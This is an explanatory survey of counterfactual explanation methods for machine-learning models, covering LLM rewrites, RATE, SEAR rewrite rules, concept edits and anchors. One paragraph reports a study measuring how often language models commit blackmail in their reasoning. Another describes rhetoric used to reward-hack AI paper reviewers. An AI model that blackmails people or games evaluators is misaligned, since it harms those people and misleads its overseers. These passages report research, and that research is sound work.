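Language models tend to make the same changes to different texts. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, along with an expert's feedback on each. When told to make only necessary corrections, the models still used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns. Students who revised their own essays typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. The expert feedback may have called for some of the models' changes, but all three models shifted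 the essays in a similar direction, while the students' revisions varied in direction.

An edit to a text's style can also change its meaning. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because the perks did not outweigh the cons. Asked to fix only the grammar, Claude Haiku removed "perhaps" and reversed the student's reason, writing that the *drawbacks* did not outweigh the *benefits*. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) cites earlier work in which rewriting unintentionally changed characters' professions. If a rewriter turned a male surgeon into a female nurse, nobody could tell whether gender or profession had changed the model's answer.

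The three models in the essay study were small, but stronger models also edit too much. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) put bugs into correct programs to create 400 tasks with a known smallest repair. Even GPT-5.5 rewrote more than it needed to. Telling models to preserve the original code cut the average surplus change by a third, from 0.195 to 0.131 on a measure of edit distance, and the programs also worked slightly more often. An instruction to "change nothing else" is therefore worth including, although most of the surplus remained.

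Research on grammar correction suggests two other remedies. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) reports that models simply told to correct errors also swap synonyms and polish sentences that were already fine. It also reports that giving a model several texts at once unexpectedly improved its minimal edits. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) has one model correct the same text several times and keeps only the changes that appear in enough of the versions. Voting would also remove occasional unwanted changes from a concept edit, but not unwanted changes that the model makes every time.

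### Inputs unlike the training data

A model learns from ordinary text and photographs, and its behaviour on other inputs may be erratic. If an investigator covers a dog's head with a grey square and the model's answer changes, the model may have relied on the head, or it may have reacted to the square. Deleting the word "dog" from a question creates the same ambiguity, because "Do you see the white small?" no longer mentions a dog but is also ungrammatical. A rule based on such a change may describe how the model handles broken inputs and fail on the intact inputs it receives in use.

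Language models usually write fluent sentences, but their edits become strange when the concept being changed doesn't apply to the text. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to change the sentiment of chatbot replies. One reply neutrally asked whether someone wanted their clothes folded to the same size or perfectly square. After two rewrites, it asked whether the clothes were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". The researchers decided to use only datasets where the concept clearly applied.

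An edit that doesn't fit its context can also hide an effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) edited sentences in models' written reasoning and measured how often the models went on to commit blackmail. Sentences taken from the researchers, another model or a different context changed the rate only slightly. Replacements that the model itself generated at the same point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail altogether. The sentences from elsewhere often didn't fit, and the model continued as if they weren't there or soon wrote something that overrode them. The paper edited reasoning rather than inputs, but its results suggest that an unchanged answer after a clumsy edit is weak evidence that the concept doesn't matter.

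Researchers can look for unnatural edits by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the edited texts. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, produce a version of each text for every value of a concept, and their theory requires that every version could have occurred in the training data. They check whether the model consistently assigns much higher probability to the versions with one value. If it does, that value may just be more common, but the edits for other values may also be longer or less fluent. The check requires the model's word probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

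### RATE

Language models keep making off-target changes, so Reber and colleagues looked for a way to cancel them. They studied reward models, which developers use to score replies to prompts when training chatbots. They wanted to know how much a concept such as length or positive sentiment raises the score.

Comparing the average scores of positive and negative replies doesn't answer this, because the negative replies may also contain more typos. Comparing each reply with a rewritten version avoids that problem but introduces the rewriter's own changes. RATE, which stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, compares two rewrites instead:

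1. Take a reply and note whether it has the concept.
2. Have a language model rewrite it to reverse the concept and change nothing else.
3. Have the same model rewrite the result to restore the concept.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the concept from the score of the one with it. Ignore the original's score.
5. Average these differences separately for replies that originally had the concept and replies that didn't, then combine the two averages in proportion to the size of each group.

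Each of the two averages is useful on its own, because making helpful replies unhelpful may have a larger or smaller effect than making unhelpful replies helpful.

To test the method, the researchers chose a concept that should not matter at all, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One review went through these versions:

| Version | Opening words | Starts with a vowel | Score |
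|---|---|---|---|
| Original | It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | Great to see some of my favorite stars | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | It was great to see some of my favorite stars | Yes | −5.6 |

GPT-4o corrected the typos without being asked. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives the false result that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The two rewrites have the same score, so RATE, which compares them, correctly finds no effect.

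#### Why the changes cancel

Split a reply's score into two parts. One part, *a*, depends on the concept and on everything the rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic. It equals *a*₁ when the concept is present and *a*₀ when it is absent, so the true effect is *a*₁ − *a*₀. The other part, *b*, depends on incidental features that the rewriter may alter, such as typos and formatting. For a reply that starts out with the concept, the scores are:

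| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | *a*₁ + *b* |
| Rewrite | *a*₀ + *b*′ |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | *a*₁ + *b*″ |

Subtracting the rewrite from the original gives (*a*₁ − *a*₀) + (*b* − *b*′). The second bracket is the bias, and averaging over more replies does not remove it. Rewriting the rewrite, then subtracting the first rewrite from the second, gives (*a*₁ − *a*₀) + (*b*″ − *b*′). If *b*′ and *b*″ have the same average, the second bracket averages to zero, leaving only the true effect. The same argument works for replies that start out without the concept.

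This depends on two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's incidental changes have the same distribution in both directions. For example, GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it removes a concept as when it restores one. Reber and colleagues' formal version also requires that the incidental features of a rewrite don't depend on those of the text it started from. Typo correction meets this requirement, since a text with no typos stays that way. Shortening every text by a tenth would violate it, because the second rewrite would be shorter than the first.

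The second assumption is that the two parts of the score add, so a typo must lower the score by the same number of points in a positive review as in a negative one.

One of the researchers' randomly sampled examples shows how the method can fail. The original text, a detailed summary of a conversation about treatment for anxiety, scored 0.164. GPT-4o made it unhelpful by reducing it to "There are pills and talking", which scored 0.047. Nobody could recover the summary from those five words. When asked to make the text helpful again, GPT-4o replied with a request for more details, which scored 0.040. RATE therefore records that helpfulness slightly lowered the score, whereas the simple comparison of the original with the unhelpful version gives a rise of 0.117. The method is a poor fit for concepts that consist of information, because the first rewrite deletes information that the second has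 to restore.

#### The experiments

In the vowel experiment, the estimates from unedited reviews and from single rewrites became less accurate as the researchers added more typos, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

They then tested whether length affected a classifier that judges whether a review is positive, which it presumably shouldn't. They took about 9,100 film reviews and varied the link between length and sentiment, from no link to every positive review being long and every negative one short. As the link strengthened, comparing unedited reviews made length seem increasingly important. Estimates from single rewrites started near zero and grew steadily more negative, while RATE's stayed near zero. In a third test, on 5,148 replies, they expected helpfulness to have a real, positive effect. As they strengthened the link between helpfulness and complexity, RATE's estimate changed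 little, while the estimate from unedited replies increased.

On widely used reward models, RATE gave much smaller estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than comparing unedited replies did, and larger estimates of the effect of sentiment. Much of reward models' supposed preference for long answers may therefore come from how people measured it. The method is also cheap, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 reviews twice.

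These tests support RATE when a rewriter's main side effect is tidying the text, the case that best fits the assumptions. They don't cover side effects that accumulate with each rewrite.

RATE also can't be applied directly to flips. Suppose the rewriter's tidying lifts every reply well above a pass mark. Changing the concept might then never flip the verdict, though it would have flipped it on the untidied original. An investigator can avoid this by using the score or probability behind the model's answer, if the model reports one. Because the errors cancel only on average, RATE can correct a general claim about a dataset, but not a local rule based on a single bad edit.

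### Rewriting in opposite directions

A simpler safeguard is to edit in both directions and check whether the effects are opposite. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite 120 scientific papers, and had five language models, including GPT-5.5, review the results. Emphasising favourable evidence more raised the average overall score by 0.29, and emphasising it less lowered the score by 0.30. But highlighting a paper's contributions raised the score by 0.19, and blending them into the text also raised it, by 0.05. Someone who tested only highlighting would have credited it with the whole 0.19, when some of that probably came from having a language model rewrite the paper at all.

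*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to accept or reject explanations of a reward model. If the model is supposed to reward some behaviour, adding it to the lower-scoring of two replies should raise that reply's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring reply should lower that reply's score. If the rewriter improves every reply it edits, an explanation will tend to pass the first test and fail the second. When GPT-4o proposed the explanations for one reward model, 45.6% passed the first test, but only 35.6% passed both.

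### Checking the edits

The most direct check is for people to read the edited texts. Reber and colleagues did this and found that GPT-4o sometimes answered a question it was supposed to rewrite, so they changed the instructions. Reading worked well for confirming that the intended concept had changed, they report, but less well for spotting small changes in grammar or tone. Toker and colleagues regard even human-written counterfactuals as an imperfect stand-in for the true ones, so they generate texts from a known set of causes.

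A second language model can check far more edits than people can. It labels the concept in each version without being told which is the original, and the investigator discards the edit if the label hasn't changed. The same model can label tone, topic and other properties that should have stayed the same. Reber and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Fryer and others that graded rewrites on fluency, whether the intended attribute was present, and whether the label and meaning stayed the same. These checks cover only the properties someone listed, and a model similar to the rewriter may overlook the same things.

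An investigator can use a control edit, which is a harmless edit to the same texts, and take the share of answers that change as a baseline. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. It changed its answer to 14.1% when they reworded one sentence and left the gender alone. Nearly all of the apparent sensitivity to gender could therefore be sensitivity to any change in the text.

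A control edit has to change about as much of the text as the concept edit it is compared with. When Yang and colleagues reworded 5% of a medical message, the advice on whether to manage the problem at home flipped 6% of the time, and when they reworded 60%, it flipped 14% of the time. They therefore had a language model paraphrase each text until the share of changed words closely matched that of the concept edit. They also tried adding an irrelevant sentence about a family member coming to the appointment.

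An earlier study reported that gender and writing style affected medical advice. When this was rechecked using matched paraphrases, only 5 of 120 comparisons showed a significant difference. All 5 were for one smaller model and for messages with added exclamations and emphasis, and none involved gender. Rerunning the same prompt would have been too weak a control, because of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had effects larger than the model's random variation, but 12 of those were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

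A strict control could hide real effects, so the researchers tested it on two cases where they knew what to expect. First, they swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?" The two models flipped 87% and 96% of their answers, far more than after a paraphrase. Then they made the patient one year older and asked the same question. For the smaller model, four of five measures showed no significant difference from a paraphrase, and the fifth was borderline.

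A concept may still have an effect even if a test finds no difference between editing it and paraphrasing the text. Paraphrases can change the meaning slightly, so the edit needs a larger effect to stand out, and most of the medical tests used only 100 cases. In a larger test with short biographies, changing a man to a woman clearly lowered the probability that Qwen3-32B gave to "professor" relative to "nurse", but it changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did.

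## How are recurring edits merged into general rules?

Stoikou and colleagues merged their local rules by reading the flips and describing the patterns they saw. A program can instead find recurring edits and count how often each one flips the answer. Few methods do this, and Amgoud and Cooper point out that most counterfactual methods still explain only single cases.

### Replacement rules for text

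Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, looked for rewordings that keep a sentence's meaning but change a model's answer. They expressed these as search-and-replace rules called SEARs, such as "color → colour", which each change the answer on many inputs. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, list two methods that explain language models through general rules, and SEAR is the one that works without access to a model's internals.

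Ribeiro and colleagues used only inputs that the model got right, so any flip caused by a rewording that keeps the meaning is a mistake. Many of ViLT's flips could not be judged this way.

To find rewordings, the researchers translate each sentence into Portuguese and French and back again. This produces many paraphrases and a probability *P*(*x*′|*x*) for each paraphrase *x*′ of a sentence *x*. These probabilities are not comparable between sentences, because a sentence with ten perfect paraphrases splits its probability among all ten. The researchers therefore divide by the probability of getting the original sentence back:

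*S*(*x*, *x*′) = min(1, *P*(*x*′|*x*) / *P*(*x*|*x*))

A paraphrase counts as equivalent if *S* is at least 0.0008, so it can be up to 1,250 times less probable than the original. The researchers chose this threshold by asking crowd workers which pairs had the same meaning and finding the value that best separated those pairs from the rest.

One visual question-answering model answered "pink" to "What color is the tray?" but "green" to "What colour is the tray?", "Which color is the tray?" and "What color is it?" It also answered "green" to "How color is tray?", but that paraphrase is useless because it is ungrammatical.

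The program then derives several candidate rules from each flip. It starts with the shortest replacement that turns the original into the paraphrase, such as "what → which". It adds versions that include a neighbouring word, such as "what color → which color", and versions that replace a word with its part of speech, such as "what NOUN → which NOUN". It applies every candidate to the whole dataset and drops those that keep the meaning less than 90% of the time. "What → which" fails this test because it produces questions like "Which is he doing?", but "what NOUN → which NOUN" passes.

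#### Choosing a few rules

Thousands of candidates may remain, and a person will read only a limited number, *B*. Ribeiro and colleagues look for the set *R* of at most *B* rules that maximises

Σ*ₓ* max*ᵣ*∈*R* *S*(*x*, *r*(*x*)) · SEA(*x*, *r*(*x*))

Here *r*(*x*) is the sentence *x* after rule *r* changes it, and SEA is 1 if the change keeps the meaning and flips the answer, and 0 otherwise. Only the best-scoring flip for each sentence counts, so a rule adds almost nothing to the total if another rule already flips the same answers.

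Suppose there are four candidates and room for two. The table gives invented scores for the questions that each candidate flips:

| Rule | Tray's color? | Jet's color? | Cat's color? | What kind of floor? | Where is the jet? | How is the desk? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| what NOUN → which NOUN | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | – | – | 2.9 |
| what color → which color | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | – | – | – | 2.3 |
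| color → colour | 0.9 | 0.9 | – | – | – | – | 1.8 |
| where/how is → where's/how's | – | – | – | – | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The program picks rules greedily, taking whichever adds most at each step. It first picks "what NOUN → which NOUN", which adds 2.9. After that, "what color → which color" would add nothing, and "color → colour" would add only 0.2, by raising two scores from 0.8 to 0.9. The contraction rule has the lowest total of the four, but it would add 1.3, so the program picks it next and reaches 4.2.

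Greedy selection can miss the best set. Suppose the program must choose two rules, every flip scores 1, and the three available rules flip questions {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 5} and {3, 4, 6}. The program takes the first rule because it flips the most questions, and either of the others then adds one more, for a total of five. The second and third rules together flip all six. Finding the best set is impractical for large problems, but a rule never adds more to the total when chosen later than it would have earlier, so greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

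Finally, a person accepts or rejects each selected rule. After a rejection, the program recalculates the rest of the set.

#### The rules and their flips

Ribeiro and colleagues tested a visual question-answering model, a model that answers questions about a paragraph, and a classifier of film reviews:

| Task | Replacement | Example | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | what NOUN → which NOUN | What/Which kind of floor is it? *wood/marble* | 3.9% |
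| Images | who is → who's, and similar | Who is/Who's holding the baby? *woman/man* | 3.3% |
| Images | color → colour | What color/colour is the jet? *gray/blue* | 2.2% |
| Images | where is → where's, and similar | Where is/Where's the jet? *sky/airport* | 2.1% |
| Paragraphs | ? → ?? | How long is the Rhine?/?? *1,230 km/more than 1,050,000* | 3% |
| Reviews | is → was | Ray Charles is/was legendary. *positive/negative* | 4% |
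| Reviews | movie → film | Yeah, the movie/film pretty much sucked. *negative/positive* | 2% |
| Reviews | film → movie | Excellent film/movie. *positive/negative* | 1% |

The percentages measure each rule's support as a share of all the inputs the model got right, including those that don't contain the words in the rule. The flip rate among the inputs a rule applies to is therefore higher. If a tenth of the questions contained "color", for example, the 2.2% would mean a flip rate of 22%.

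Some of the rules probably reflect gaps in the training data. The image model's training questions never began with "which", and Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that "colour" was rare because the data came mostly from Americans. The rules also show that even a small off-target change can matter in a concept edit, since shortening "what is" to "what's" may flip the answer by itself.

#### Comparison with people

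The researchers first tested whether the program found individual flips as well as people did. For each task, they took 100 inputs and gave three crowd workers ten attempts at each. Other workers judged whether the meaning had stayed the same. For questions about images, people succeeded in 34% of cases and the program in 36%. When people chose from the program's five best suggestions, they succeeded in 45%. The corresponding figures for film reviews were 25%, 26% and 33%.

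People did much worse at finding general rules. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students, graduates and professors with graduate training in machine learning or language processing to write up to ten rules per task. The same experts then reviewed 20 of the program's rules for each task:

| | Images | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers flipped by experts' own rules | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Correct answers flipped by SEARs the experts accepted | 14.2% | 10.9% |
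| Both sets together | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Minutes spent writing rules | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| Minutes spent reviewing SEARs | 10.1 | 5.4 |
| SEARs accepted, out of 20 | 8.7 | 17.3 |

The experts worked by hand for about a quarter of an hour, while the program could try every candidate on every input. The researchers counted the flips on the same data that both had searched, so the rates may be lower on new inputs. The program had more candidates to choose from, so chance may have raised its rates more.

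The method needs human review. Every rule had passed the automatic 90% test, but the experts rejected more than half of the rules for images. One rejected rule deleted "on" after a verb, turning "What are the planes parked on?" into "What are the planes parked?" Without the review, changes in the model's answers after edits like this would have counted as its mistakes.

Ribeiro and colleagues then tried to fix the models by applying the rules that at least 20 experts had accepted, 4 for images and 16 for reviews, to the training data and retraining. On inputs altered by the same rules, the image model's error rate fell from 12.6% to 1.4% and the review classifier's from 12.6% to 3.4%. Errors on ordinary inputs barely changed. Most of the flips disappeared once the models had trained on the altered wording, which supports the idea that unfamiliar wording caused them. It doesn't show that the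 retrained models could handle rewordings outside those rules.

### Concept edits accumulated over photographs

SEARs concern wording, but most change rules in this field concern concepts. In *Conceptual Edits as Counterfactual Explanations*, Filandrianos, Thomas and colleagues (2022) look for the smallest change in an image's contents that would move it to another class, then add up these changes over many images. They use photographs labelled with the objects they contain, and compare each one with others that the classifier put in a different class, rather than altering any photograph.

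#### The cost of an edit

The size of an edit depends on a hierarchy of concepts. Suppose cats and dogs are mammals, ants are insects, mammals and insects are animals, and a top node covers everything. An edit's size is the number of steps between the old concept and the new one, so replacing a cat with a dog takes 2 steps and replacing it with an ant takes 4. Deleting a concept means replacing it with the top node, which takes 3 steps for a cat, and adding a cat takes the same 3 steps in reverse. Adding the vaguer concept "animal" takes only 1. An investigator can give particular steps more weight to discourage unrealistic edits.

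The program turns one list of concepts into another by finding the pairing with the smallest total edit distance. It can turn {cat, insect} into {animal} with a distance of 4 either by generalising "cat" and deleting "insect" (2 + 2) or by deleting "cat" and generalising "insect" (3 + 1).

A cheap edit is useful only if the classifier's output also changes a lot. For two images *a* and *b*, with edit cost *D*(*a*, *b*) and classifier output *F*, Filandrianos and colleagues define the significance of the change as

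σ(*a*, *b*) = |*F*(*a*) − *F*(*b*)| / *D*(*a*, *b*)

The method connects all the images in a network and finds the shortest route from an image to any image in the target class. The length of each step, 1/σ, is the edit distance between two images divided by the difference in the model's outputs. If two photographs differ by one cat, an edit distance of 3, and the outputs differ by 0.6, the step has length 5. If the outputs differ by only 0.1, it has length 30. A route can pass through other images. For example, one route from "bedroom" to "computer room" first adds a person, then two more people and two more laptops.

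#### Adding up the edits

The investigator chooses a region of the dataset, such as every image that contains an animal, and a target class. The program finds the cheapest route for each image and gives every concept an importance score:

importance = (times added − times removed) / number of images in the region

A replacement counts as one removal and one addition. In the researchers' example, the target is "veterinarian's office" and the region has three images:

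| Contents | Current class | Edits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | Veterinarian's office | None |
| Insect | Bedroom | Add a human, replace the insect with a cat |
| Human, sofa | Bedroom | Replace the human with a cat, remove the sofa |

"Cat" scores 2/3, "insect" and "sofa" each score −1/3, and "human" scores 0 because it was added once and removed once. The general rule is that images in this region tend to reach the target class by gaining a cat.

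#### Results on shapes and rooms

The researchers first tested whether the method could recover a planted rule. CLEVR-Hans3 is a dataset of computer-generated shapes in three classes. One class contains a large cube and a large cylinder, and in the training images the large cube is always grey. A classifier trained on these images scored 99% on similar ones, but on test images with cubes of random colours it scored only 0.27 out of 1 for that class. When the researchers added up the edits that led into that class, the top additions were "grey", "grey large cube" and "grey large object". They used the test images, where cube colours vary, so this result was not merely due to every large cube being grey.

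A second planted rule is harder to confirm. Another class contains a small metal cube and a small sphere, and in training the sphere was always metal too. Edits that moved inputs out of that class often removed "metal", but they would do so even if the classifier relied only on the metal cube.

Filandrianos and colleagues then applied the method to photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, and a classifier trained to recognise places. The most common edits for changing the classification from "bedroom" to "kitchen" removed beds and dogs and added refrigerators. Those for changing "bedroom" to "veterinarian's office" added cats and dogs and removed televisions but not beds. Edits for changing other rooms to "computer room" often added people but never computers. The researchers found that most of the images classified as computer rooms showed people in laboratory-like rooms with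 no computers, which explained what had looked like a bug.

The researchers concluded that the classifier uses the presence of a bed to identify a veterinarian's office, but this rule may reflect their choice of photographs rather than the classifier's behaviour. They had selected images that contained either a bed or a dining table, so most of the images that the classifier labelled as veterinarians' offices probably had one or the other, regardless of which features it used.

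Another weakness of comparing existing photographs is that two photographs whose lists differ by one cat also differ in lighting, camera angle and other unlabelled details. Adding up the edits does not remove differences that regularly accompany cats, so the accumulated edits are better evidence of what the classes tend to contain than of what would change the model's answer.

### Objects in relation to each other

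A list of objects leaves out how many there are and how they relate. A photograph with one cyclist has the same list as one with dozens, and the list doesn't show whether a helmet is on a rider's head or hanging from the handlebars. A follow-up by the same group, *Choose your Data Wisely* (2023), included some relations in the descriptions of objects. *Structure Your Data* (Dimitriou, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2024) replaced the lists with graphs, in which each object is a node and each relation, such as "wearing", is a link.

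The distance between two images is measured by how much editing it takes to turn one image's graph into the other's. Calculating this exactly for every pair would take far too long, so Dimitriou and colleagues approximate it for about half the pairs and train a neural network to position similar graphs close together. The program then retrieves the nearest image in the target class.

On photographs of birds, the graph method needed an average of 10.5 edits to reach the other class, against 11.7 for the 2023 method. On Visual Genome, a dataset of everyday scenes, it needed 12.1 against 12.2 for densely linked scenes, and both methods needed 19.7 in a random sample. Student volunteers preferred the graph method's choice of image 49% of the time and the 2023 method's 19% of the time, and were otherwise undecided. In a separate test, volunteers studied the explanations and then sorted new bird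 photographs into two classes. They got 94% right, or 89% if they had studied the graphs and edits without pictures.

Graphs also let general rules describe how concepts are related. Dimitriou and colleagues count edits to triples, each made of two concepts and the link between them. The common edits for changing "pedestrian" to "driver" add "helmet on head" and "man on bike" and delete "seat on bike", presumably because a rider covers the seat. These edits give a more specific rule than "add a helmet", but a specific triple recurs less often than a single concept, so each rule rests on fewer cases. *U-CECE* (Dimitriou, Chaidos and colleagues, 2026) lets the investigator choose between single concepts, simple relations and full graphs, depending on the data and computing time available.

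### Making the proposed edits

*V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) carries out the edits that these methods propose. An image generator adds, removes or replaces one object at a time until the classifier changes its answer. On the Visual Genome sample, the earlier methods proposed about 12 object edits per image for ResNet18, an older classifier, but about 2.5 were enough to change its answer. The general rules also involved fewer edits. For bedrooms classified by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, the 2023 method gave non-zero importance to 121 edits, and V-CECE to 12. Most of the differences between the paired photographs were therefore not needed to change the classifier's answer.

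When edits are made in sequence, the result doesn't show which one changed the answer. If the answer flips after the third edit, the third may have been enough alone, or all three may have been necessary. The image generator can also add visible faults. Spanos and colleagues edited street scenes that the classifier DenseNet used to decide whether a car should stop or move. On the images that people reviewed, it took 5.2 edits on average to change DenseNet's answer, while people thought 2.2 were enough. After the last edit, people judged only 60% of the images free of visible faults. The researchers suggest that DenseNet doesn't use the concepts that people use, but it may also have reacted to the faults. Repainting a region with the object that was already there would help to distinguish these explanations.

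### Logical rules from altered copies of one image

In *Neural Logic Vision Language Explainer*, Yang, Liu and Lin merge edits to a single photograph. Their method, NeurLogX, makes 100 copies of the photograph, hides five random objects in each and swaps the positions of two others. It then asks the model the same question about every copy. If the model gives its original answer, the copy becomes a positive fact; otherwise it becomes a negative fact. A separate program lists the objects, their properties and their positions in each copy.

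The method then looks for a logical rule that is true of as many positive facts and as few negative facts as possible. In one of the researchers' examples, the question is "Is there a blender to the right of the yellow drink?" and the model answers "yes". Five copies might look like this:

| Copy | Blender visible | Glass visible | Blender right of glass | Answer | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
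| Bowl hidden | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Spoon hidden | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Blender hidden | No | Yes | No | No | Negative |
| Glass hidden | Yes | No | No | No | Negative |
| Blender and glass swapped | Yes | Yes | No | No | Negative |

The rule "if there is a blender, the answer is yes" wrongly covers the last two copies. "If there is a blender and a glass, the answer is yes" still wrongly covers the last one. Only a rule that includes the objects' relative position fits all five. NeurLogX learned such a rule for the model LXMERT: yes ← Blender(X) ∧ Right(X, Y) ∧ Glass(Y).

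Older programs for learning logical rules tried candidate rules one at a time and took more than an hour per image. Yang and colleagues use a small neural network that learns how much weight to give each property and relation at each of three steps, then build the rule from those with the highest weights. This takes about five minutes.

Yang and colleagues tested the rules on another 100 copies of each of 100 photographs. The rules matched the models' answers for 95% of the new copies on GQA, whose questions come from templates, and for 81–83% on VQA, whose questions people wrote. These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline, because a rule that always predicted the original answer would also score well if hiding a few objects rarely changed the answer. Both models answered "woman" for every copy when asked "Who is wearing the dress?", so there were no negative facts and nothing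 for a rule to explain. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had learned to associate dresses with women and could answer without the picture.

In a separate study, participants judged the rules correct in 72% of their votes. This is weaker evidence about the model than the new copies are, because people may favour a rule that matches their own reasoning. The method can't express rules about counting, and it usually fails on questions about the whole scene, such as the weather.

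Each condition rule that NeurLogX produces describes a single photograph. To get a global rule, an investigator would still have to merge the rules from many photographs.

### What merging keeps and discards

| | SEAR | Accumulated concept edits | NeurLogX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the edit | Kept | Additions and removals cancel | Objects are only hidden or swapped |
| Direction of the answer | Right to wrong | Into a chosen class | Same or different |
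| Context | Neighbouring words | A concept shared by the region, or relations in the graph version | Objects and positions in one image |
| Edits that didn't flip the answer | Not counted against a rule | Not collected | Used as positive facts |

The film-review rules show why direction matters. In the examples, "movie → film" made reviews seem more positive and "film → movie" made them seem more negative. SEAR keeps these as two rules. A score that subtracts removals from additions could give "film" a value near zero if a region contained both kinds of edit. "Human" scored zero in the veterinary example for this reason, the same score as a concept that no edit had touched. Reporting additions and removals separately would prevent this, but it still wouldn't show which concept replaced which. "Replace the human with a cat" would be recorded only as a human removed and a cat added.

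Context determines how narrowly a rule can apply. SEAR can restrict a replacement to questions where a noun follows "what", but it can restrict one to questions about counting only if the counting words are next to the replaced words. It could not have shown whether ViLT responded differently to red and silver because of the colours or because of the types of question.

SEAR's objective doesn't count edits that leave the answer unchanged, so a rule that flips 45 of 1,000 questions would rank above one that flips 40 of 50, if the paraphrases scored equally well. That suits someone who wants to find as many bugs as possible, but the second rule is much better at predicting when an answer will change. SEAR applies every rule to every input, so an investigator could report each rule's precision without extra computation. Accumulated concept edits still need to be compared with images that already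 contain the added concept and stay in their original class. If most bedrooms with a cat are still classified as bedrooms, "add a cat" is a poor rule for changing the class to "veterinarian's office", however often it appears among the smallest edits.

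## How are rules about feature values merged into one rule set?

SEARs and accumulated concept edits describe what happens when an input changes. For tables of data, such as loan applications, researchers more often merge rules about feature values, like "if the applicant is 25 or under and has no job, deny". Every row has the same columns, so a program can compare rules from different cases column by column and widen, narrow or drop them. *MAGIX* (Puri, Gupta and colleagues, 2017), an early attempt, used LIME to find the conditions that mattered in single cases and a genetic algorithm to combine them into rules for each class.

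### Growing a rule until the answer holds

An anchor is a set of conditions under which the model almost always gives the same answer. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the example of a model that rates "This movie is not bad" as positive. If the model still answers "positive" almost every time "not" and "bad" are kept and the other words are changed, those two words form an anchor.

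Let *x* be the original input, *f* the model and *A* a set of conditions that *x* meets. The program generates edited versions *z* of *x* that still meet *A*. The precision of *A* is the probability that the model's answer survives the edit:

prec(*A*) = *P*(*f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) | *z* meets *A*)

*A* is an anchor if its precision is at least *τ*, which the researchers set to 0.95. Nobody can test every possible version, so the program estimates precision from samples and requires

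*P*(prec(*A*) ≥ *τ*) ≥ 1 − *δ*

With *δ* at 0.05, it accepts a 5% risk that the true precision falls short.

To edit a table row, the program keeps the values named in the rule and takes the rest from another case. For text, it swaps the remaining words for similar ones, and for an image, it lays a different picture over the remaining parts.

The search starts with an empty rule, which applies to everything, and tries adding each condition that the case meets. To save queries, it samples mostly from candidate rules whose ranking is uncertain. It keeps the ten most precise candidates, extends each by one more condition, and repeats. It returns the rule with the largest coverage among those that pass the threshold.

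A rule that lists every feature of the case always passes, so the search always finds a rule, but such a rule covers hardly any other cases. Anchors get long when the model is nearly undecided. One model gave a man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that answer needed nine of his twelve features. Other anchors are short and informative. For a model that predicted bad loans, a credit score of 649 or below was enough for the answer "bad loan".

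An anchor's precision also depends on the edits used to measure it. A visual question-answering model answered "dog" to "What animal is featured in this picture?", and the anchor for this answer was the single word "What". One of the edited questions was "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?", which the model also answered with "dog". The anchor does show that the model's answer depends little on the rest of the question, but the rule's precision could be quite different on questions that people would actually ask.

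### Choosing a few anchors

Each anchor starts from a single case. To describe the model more widely, Ribeiro and colleagues use greedy selection to choose a fixed number of anchors that together apply to as many cases as possible. On data about released prisoners, anchors for one model applied to 4.8% of test cases on average, but ten chosen this way applied to about half. Selection doesn't change the rules themselves, so two chosen anchors may give different answers for the same case. The researchers think this is unlikely, because every anchor is precise and the selection favours rules that don't overlap. If it happens, they suggest alerting the user and perhaps raising the threshold.

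They also tested whether anchors help people predict a model's answers, using 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. For two tables of data, the students saw ten of the model's predictions, then one explanation, then a second. After each step, they predicted the model's answers for ten new cases. For two photographs, they predicted its answers to 20 questions before and after seeing an explanation. The explanations were either anchors or LIME scores, and the students could answer "I don't know".

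| | Income | Re-arrest | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no explanation | 54.8% | 83.1% | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Correct, LIME | 68.3% | 98.1% | 57.5% | 76.3% |
| Correct, anchor | 100% | 97.8% | 93.0% | 98.9% |
| Attempted, LIME | 89.2% | 55.4% | 71.5% | 54.2% |
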